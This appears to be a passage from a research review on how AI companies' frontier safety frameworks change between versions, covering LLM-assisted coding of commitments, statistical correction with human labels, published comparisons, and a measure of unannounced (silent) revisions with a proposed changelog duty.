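**False matches.** A model that has to match an old promise to a passage in the later version may choose one that merely resembles it. The closest evidence comes from *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, where GPT-5.1 completed lists of synonyms and added wrong words faster than it recovered missing ones. Checking the model's quotations against the text will not catch this error, because the passage does appear in the later version. Researchers can measure the error by deleting several promises from a copy of the later version and asking the model to find their counterparts. The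 model should answer "none" unless the copy contains another passage on the same matter.

A language model may mistake a firm tone for an obligation. "Safety is central to everything we do" sounds firm but requires no specific action. Halterman and Keith found that one model sometimes chose a label because the same word appeared in the text. For example, it chose "rally" for an event that the codebook defined as a demonstration. A model coding safety frameworks could make a similar mistake with "commitment" or "robust". In *Nothing to See Here* (2026), a model that checked documents for traces of earlier revisions sometimes mistook general policy statements for such traces. Neither study tested obligations directly. A codebook can reduce the risk by requiring the model to name the actor, the verb and the required action before it labels a clause.

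**Sensitivity to version order.** All four models that Halterman and Keith tested changed some labels when the categories appeared in a different order. Researchers who use models to compare two answers often run each comparison both ways. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), for example, averages judges' scores over the two orders. Framework researchers could do the same by presenting the later version as if it were the earlier one. A loosening should then become a tightening, and a removal should become an addition. Mixed changes, of which Zhu flagged 54, are an exception because Zhu's rule counts them as weakened whichever version comes first.

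### Correcting totals with human labels

Human coders can correct a total without labelling every row. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a method called design-based supervised learning, in which the researcher chooses rows for human coding at random, with known probabilities. The differences between the human and model labels in that sample give an estimate of the model's average error, which the researcher then removes from the total. For a simple share, the calculation is:

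corrected share = model's share in all rows + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Here a label is 1 for a loosening and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model labels 225 of 300 changes (75%) as loosenings. A person then codes a random sample of 60.

| In the sample of 60 | Human: loosening | Human: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: loosening | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Model: other | 2 | 10 | 12 |
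| Total | 42 | 18 | 60 |

The model labeled 48 of the 60 sampled changes as loosenings and the person labeled 42, so the average difference is −6 / 60, or −10 percentage points. Applying this difference to the model's 75% share for the full set gives a corrected share of 65%. The human labels alone would have given 42 / 60, or 70%, which is probably too high because the model labeled a larger share of changes as loosenings in the sample (80%) than in the full set (75%).

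The 95% margin of error is about 9 points for the corrected share and about 10 for the human labels alone, so the model's labels on the other 240 rows add little precision. They would add more if the model were more accurate. With only three disagreements, all in the same direction, the margin for the corrected share would be about 5 points.

Rows can have different chances of entering the sample if the correction weights them accordingly. Suppose repeat runs disagreed on 100 of the 300 rows, and a person codes 40 of those and 20 of the other 200. Each disputed row in the sample then stands for 2.5 rows, and each undisputed one for 10. If the person finds 8 fewer loosenings than the model among the disputed rows and 1 fewer among the others, the correction is −(8 × 2.5 + 1 × 10) / 300, which is again −10 points. Without the weights it would be −9 / 60, or −15 points, because disputed rows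 are overrepresented in the sample. A researcher with human labels for Zhu's 249 disputed rows would therefore also need them for a random sample of the other 461.

The method performed well in its developers' tests on 18 labelling tasks, with little bias and confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. Baumann and colleagues found that it and a similar technique reduced false positives to the expected rate, but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. The false positive rate was about 10% with 100 human labels alone, and 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction.

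Any correction treats the human labels as the truth. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement among human coders varied widely between studies and sometimes fell below the usual thresholds. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) argues that researchers still have to justify the reference labels. For frameworks, this means having the sample coded separately by at least two people who did not write the codebook.

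The correction also applies only to totals. It might show that a model overstates loosening by 10 points, but not whether the model mislabelled Anthropic's promise to delete model weights. Researchers who want to publish reliable labels for individual promises need people to read every row. This is feasible with a few hundred rows, and the model can then serve as an extra coder, with people rechecking the rows where it disagrees with them.

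## Published comparisons of framework versions

Published comparisons of framework versions range from forum posts with no stated rules to Zhu's coded dataset. The informal ones have often identified important changes soon after a revision, but they cover only selected clauses, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common loosening is.

### Side-by-side readings

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) compares versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that scored AI companies on safety, quoted passages from both versions and commented on the differences. He called some changes "weaker" but gave no rule for choosing passages or applying the word.

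Stein-Perlman was precise about some changes, such as the one to how often Anthropic evaluates its models. Version 1.0 required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would "routinely" check whether effective compute had grown fourfold or six months had passed since the last comprehensive assessment, and would carry out a new one if either had happened. Stein-Perlman called this weaker, although he thought six months was fine for the time being.

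An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied that the policy already promised an assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman answered that if "routinely" meant every two months, Anthropic could check after 5.5 months, find that no assessment was due, and not check again until 7.5 months. Coders need this kind of counterexample to apply the permitted-conduct test.

Quoting the policy also let readers correct him. After commenters went through the wording, he withdrew his accusation that Anthropic had misdescribed one of its old thresholds.

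SaferAI, which produced the 65-criterion assessment, called the same revision weaker and vaguer. It mainly objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and mitigations with qualitative descriptions, which outsiders would have to take on trust. A reply under Stein-Perlman's post broke "weaker" down into four questions.

| Part of the policy | Weaker in version 2.0? |
|---|---|
| Threshold for automated AI research | Yes, the threshold is much higher |
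| Threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Not really, though it may exclude moderately sophisticated groups |
| ASL-3 standard for deployment | Yes, though the changes do not feel large |
| ASL-3 standard for security | No, but both versions are vague |

According to the reply, the policy had indeed become vaguer, but the old one had not been very precise either. By this count, Anthropic weakened two of four parts. Zhu later coded the same revision by commitment and found 47 loosenings and 10 tightenings, so 82% of these changes were loosenings. The two results are compatible, because a part that is no weaker overall can still contain several loosened commitments.

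Some readers wanted Anthropic to label the changes itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a forum post about the revision, found version 2.0 more "subjective, qualitative, and ambiguous" and wished the company had been more open about weakening the policy.

In 2026, another forum user built a website that shows sections from each version of Anthropic's policy side by side. After reading all the versions in a little over an hour, the user concluded that the policy had moved from commitments towards something more like a reporting policy. This was an overall impression, and the user did not label individual changes. GovAI compared version 3.0 with the older policy in more detail and gave reasons for its verdicts, but it also interpreted the changes without coding them.

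### Monitors and company ratings

The Midas Project's Watchtower covers more AI companies and continuously logs both changes to their safety policies and violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts Watchtower cases into three groups: evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them.

Only the last group involves comparing versions. Gallagher's main example is Anthropic's version 3.0, in which the company dropped its core promise to pause. In the other two groups, the text stayed the same and the dispute is about what the company did. For example, a week after xAI set its 50% limit on dishonesty, it released a model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

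One OpenAI case is hard to classify as either a violation or a revision. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. If OpenAI keeps to that reading, its commitment covers fewer models than critics thought, but a coder comparing the texts would find no edit to label.

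The three groups are useful for describing failures, but none of them covers a company that tightened a promise. Zhu observes that the Watchtower also lacks a defined measure and does not test whether loosenings are harder to spot than tightenings.

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Governance* labels the direction of changes to OpenAI's documents. It lists six significant changes over seven months: two negative for consumers, four neutral and none positive. These labels measure something different from a framework codebook. The documents are mostly consumer terms and privacy policies, and a change can be neutral for consumers but still reduce what a developer must do about catastrophic risk. The count excludes changes that ConductAtlas rated low severity.

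Ratings of whole companies are less closely tied to the text of their frameworks. One example is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In the July 2026 edition, evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

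The grades measure something broader. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, and that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth although the same edition criticised it for weakening its commitments. Both judgements of Meta can be right, because Zhu found 11 loosenings in its 2026 revision but also 13 tightenings and 57 additions.

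### Scores against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* has more explicit scoring rules. Each of its 65 criteria has a checklist, and each framework receives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on every criterion. Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

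The study became a comparison of versions partly because xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working. They rescored the affected criteria and listed seven groups of changes that lowered a score.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | Criteria with lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams test its safeguards | xAI "may also provide" unredacted documents to red teams or agencies | Third-party checks of deployment safeguards; third-party replication of safeguard tests; external auditors |
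| xAI | "Would"; "qualified" red teams; notifies law enforcement "immediately" | "May"; "vetted and qualified" red teams; "may notify" | Third-party checks of deployment safeguards; external auditors; escalation; information sharing |
| DeepMind | Lists what monitoring draws on, such as misuse incidents and updated threat models | "Post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of whether safeguards work |
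| DeepMind | Safety case "will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of whether safeguards work |
| DeepMind | Thresholds with specific abilities and figures; two for cyber attacks | Less specific thresholds; one for cyber attacks | Threshold definitions; risk tolerance |
| DeepMind | No comparison with competitors | May consider marginal risk relative to competitors | Risk tolerance |
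| DeepMind | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Advisory and challenge functions |

The list shows whether each score rose or fell, but not by how much, because it omits the earlier scores. In both xAI rows, the criterion described as external auditor involvement is labeled with the number that the study uses elsewhere for internal audit, so it is unclear which score fell.

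The seven rows also leave out every tightening, because Stelling and colleagues were illustrating how commitments had weakened. Zhu coded the same two revisions and found 17 loosenings and 10 tightenings for xAI, and 17 loosenings and 7 tightenings for DeepMind, so the seven rows are not a full account of the revisions.

xAI's earlier document was a draft, and Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders. A company arguably breaks no promise by changing a draft. Zhu includes xAI's drafts too, but they have little effect on the overall result. Leaving out the two revisions that started from a draft changes the share of loosenings from 230 of 306 (75%) to 212 of 278 (76%).

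Stelling and colleagues also noted that OpenAI's framework had lost the 2023 version's dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk. In their assessment of the later frameworks, no developer scored above 10% for having a process to identify unknown risks.

They concluded that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened promise without changelogs and stated reasons for changes. They did not measure how often developers omit this information.

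### The silent revision rate

In Zhu's method, the coder judges whether someone who read only the developer's revision account would learn of each material change to a commitment and its direction. The coder records each judgment using one of three codes.

| Code | What the reader would learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
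| Partially announced | That the commitment or its general class changed, but not the direction or substance | Microsoft's "Adjusting the update cadence" |
| Silent | Nothing that would identify the change | OpenAI's exemption for distilled and fine-tuned models |

A general phrase such as "refined processes" does not count as an announcement. But a change can count as announced without being mentioned individually, if the developer correctly describes the class of commitments affected and the direction of the change. The change to Anthropic's promise to delete model weights counts because the company said it was moving to more realistic unilateral commitments, although it did not mention deletion.

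Only the developer's own publications count in deciding whether a change is silent. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) discusses Anthropic's changes in more detail than the official announcement, but he wrote it in a personal capacity, so a change that he explained and Anthropic did not would still be scored as silent.

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form. If S is the number of silent changes, P the number of partially announced ones and M the total number of material changes, then

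strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Across the eight revisions with an account, the strict rate is (118 + 134) / 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 / 392, or 30%. The gap comes from the 134 partially announced changes, about a third of the total. For these, a reader knows roughly where to look but still has to compare the texts.

| Developer | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
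|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63 | 63 | 39 | 62% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 16 | 63% | 27% |
| Meta | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All six | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI is missing because it published no account of any revision. The ranking of the others depends on the measure. Naver has the second-highest strict rate but a lower lenient rate than DeepMind, because it only partially announced 11 of its 24 changes. Microsoft has the highest rate on both measures, but with only 21 changes, the 95% confidence interval for its strict rate runs from 65% to 95%.

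Longer accounts of a revision were not always more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to 14,274 words, yet 67% of the changes were silent on the strict measure. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long, and 48% of the changes were silent on the same measure, the lowest rate of any revision.

Zhu suggests that the number of separate items in an account matters more than its length. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate has a rank correlation of −0.58 with the number of items and −0.24 with the number of words. This evidence is weak because, with eight observations, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation with the number of items also shrinks to −0.13 if that number is divided by the number of changes the developer had to report.

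### Are loosenings harder to find?

On the strict measure, 70% of loosenings are silent, compared with 52% of tightenings. The difference nearly disappears on the lenient measure, where the figures are 33% and 30%.

| | Loosenings | Tightenings |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 57 (30%) | 26 (48%) |
| Partially announced | 69 (37%) | 12 (22%) |
| Silent | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) |
| Total | 187 | 54 |

Developers left out loosenings and tightenings entirely at about the same rate. But when they mentioned the subject of a change, they more often left the direction or substance unclear if the change was a loosening. Microsoft's word "adjusting" is typical, since it could mean a longer or a shorter interval. The result therefore depends on the boundary between "announced" and "partially announced", where Zhu's coders disagreed most.

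The gap between loosenings and tightenings also depends heavily on Google DeepMind. In its two traced revisions, all 23 loosenings are silent on the strict measure, compared with 6 of 17 tightenings. Without DeepMind, the figures are 107 of 164 loosenings (65%) and 22 of 37 tightenings (59%), so the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 6. Loosenings have the higher silent rate in seven of the eight revisions, but the difference is only 2 points in Anthropic's version 3.0, and OpenAI's revision contains just two tightenings.

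Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is structural secrecy, which Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In a specialised organisation, no single group sees everything that has changed, so the people who write a changelog would describe the changes they intended and overlook the rest. This would explain why accounts are incomplete, but not why they are less complete for changes that loosen a framework.

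The other explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation keeps the structure it shows outsiders separate from what it does. Decoupling does predict that unfavourable changes will be less visible, and Zhu thinks it fits the data better. Zhu does not accuse anyone of hiding changes, and notes that people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new procedures they helped to create. Much of the gap comes from DeepMind, so the data are a weak basis for choosing between the two explanations across the industry.

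### How far the 75% depends on the rules

Zhu labelled 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments as loosenings, including removals and relocations. The share of loosenings is very different under other rules for mixed changes and additions.

| Rule | Calculation | Loosening share |
|---|---|---|
| As coded, with mixed changes as loosenings | 230 / 306 | 75% |
| Leave out mixed changes | (230 − 53) / (306 − 54) = 177 / 252 | 70% |
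| Count mixed changes as tightenings | 177 / 306 | 58% |
| Count additions as tightenings | 230 / (306 + 173) = 230 / 479 | 48% |
| Count both as tightenings | 177 / 479 | 37% |

Zhu flagged 54 changes as mixed. The codebook requires mixed changes to be coded as loosenings, but the published totals imply that one was not, so the second row subtracts 54 changes but only 53 loosenings. The counts for the twelve revisions also add up to 307 changes to existing commitments, not 306. The extra one is in DeepMind's revision from version 2.0 to 3.0. Neither discrepancy changes the rounded shares in the table by more than one percentage point.

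The main finding, that most changes are loosenings, holds however mixed changes are counted. Loosenings make up 58% of changes even if every mixed change is counted as a tightening, and about 67% if the mixed changes are split evenly.

Additions matter more because there are 173 of them, but 57 come from Meta's 2026 revision, in which the company also renamed its framework. Without Meta, loosenings make up 219 / (282 + 116), or 55%, of changes even when additions count as tightenings. The claim that loosenings are a minority therefore depends on treating every addition as a tightening and on including one unusually large rewrite. Naver's additions also inflate the denominator, because its older framework is now available in English only as a summary.

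The pooled share also gives more weight to developers that changed more commitments.

| Developer | Loosenings among changes to existing commitments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 of 32 | 94% |
| Anthropic | 103 of 117 | 88% |
| Naver | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| Microsoft | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| xAI | 43 of 66 | 65% |
| Google DeepMind | 23 of 39 | 59% |
| Meta | 11 of 24 | 46% |

The average of these seven shares is 71%, and the average over the twelve revisions is 69%. Loosenings are a majority in nine of the twelve revisions. The exceptions are Meta's revision, DeepMind's version 3.1 (6 of 16) and xAI's revision of December 2025 (1 of 4). A developer's average can hide differences between its revisions, as with DeepMind, whose share fell from 74% in version 3.0 to 38% in version 3.1.

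These percentages describe how often developers loosened a commitment when they changed it, so they do not mean that developers loosened three-quarters of all their commitments. In Microsoft's 2026 revision, for example, Zhu traced 40 commitments and found that 27 had not materially changed.

### Revisions outside the totals

The totals cover twelve of the nineteen revisions in the corpus. The other seven are Google DeepMind's revision from version 1.0 to 2.0 and six revisions by Anthropic. Anthropic published a redline for five of its six. Zhu coded only one of these, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and kept the results separate from the main data.

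Zhu left out the redlined revisions because a redline shows every edit, which makes the silent revision rate zero by definition. The 64% rate therefore covers only revisions without a redline. Adding the five changes in version 3.1 would lower it only to 252 / 397, or 63%. If the four uncoded redlined revisions each contained ten material changes, adding those too would lower it to 252 / 437, or 58%.

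Version 3.1 had a rate of zero only because of its redline. When Zhu considered only Anthropic's two written summaries, two of the five changes were silent on the strict measure.

The omission could move the loosening share in either direction. Adding the four loosenings in version 3.1 leaves it at 75%. If the six uncoded revisions contained another 50 changes to existing commitments, the share would range from 65%, if all 50 were tightenings, to 79%, if all were loosenings. The known changes in these revisions do not suggest that most were tightenings. In version 2.2, for instance, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the attackers its security standard must withstand. That could be a substantial loosening, since criminals often get into a company through an employee's account.

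Zhu's comparisons also miss any changes between versions 2.0 and 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, because they cover only 1.0 to 2.0 and 2.2 to 3.0. If Anthropic loosened a promise in version 2.1 or 2.2, the data don't record the change, and the comparison with 3.0 starts from the looser promise. Anyone who wants to know how far Anthropic moved between 2023 and 2026 would have to code the missing steps or compare the first and last versions directly.

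Zhu released the framework texts, the codebook, the coding sheet with every earlier label, and the scripts that calculate the results. Other researchers can therefore change a rule, such as the one for mixed changes, and recalculate every figure. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, and the next version will provide a new test of the same rules.

### A duty to list each change

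Zhu uses these results to argue for a new legal requirement. A general description can satisfy both SB 53's duty to justify a modification and the EU code's duty to supply a changelog, but descriptions of this kind left a third of the changes only partially announced. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but the rates give no sign that it made revisions easier to follow.

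The proposed duty would require a developer to list every material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. For Microsoft's review interval, the entry could read, "The interval for discussing the framework changed from every six months to at least every twelve months. This loosens the commitment. The change was made to match regulatory obligations." Microsoft's own changelog left out the two intervals and the direction of the change.

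The work would be manageable. Anthropic's version 3.0, the largest revision in the data, would need 86 such entries, and the company already wrote more than 14,000 words about it. Anthropic keeps a similar record for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, moving the old text of a goal to a public archive when it completes or meaningfully modifies the goal. The entry for its red-teaming goal shows the original wording, the target date, and the dates Anthropic completed the goal and removed it from the Roadmap. The same format would suit framework commitments, although they are more numerous and harder to separate.

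Zhu's claim that a redline would satisfy the duty "mechanically" is inconsistent with the duty itself, which includes stating the direction of each change. Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five changes in version 3.1, either in the redline or anywhere else. As Zhu acknowledges, a developer could also hide a loosened promise among hundreds of punctuation edits. The requirement would work better if developers had to publish both a redline and a list of material changes, so that readers could check one against the other.

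Developers would still judge their own changes, and they have a reason to call a doubtful change neutral. DeepMind might have listed its AI-research threshold as "sharpened" under this duty too, but it would have had to put that label next to the deletion of "can or", and a regulator could then have challenged the label. The EU's AI Office could readily do this, because signatories to the code already have to send it every updated framework.
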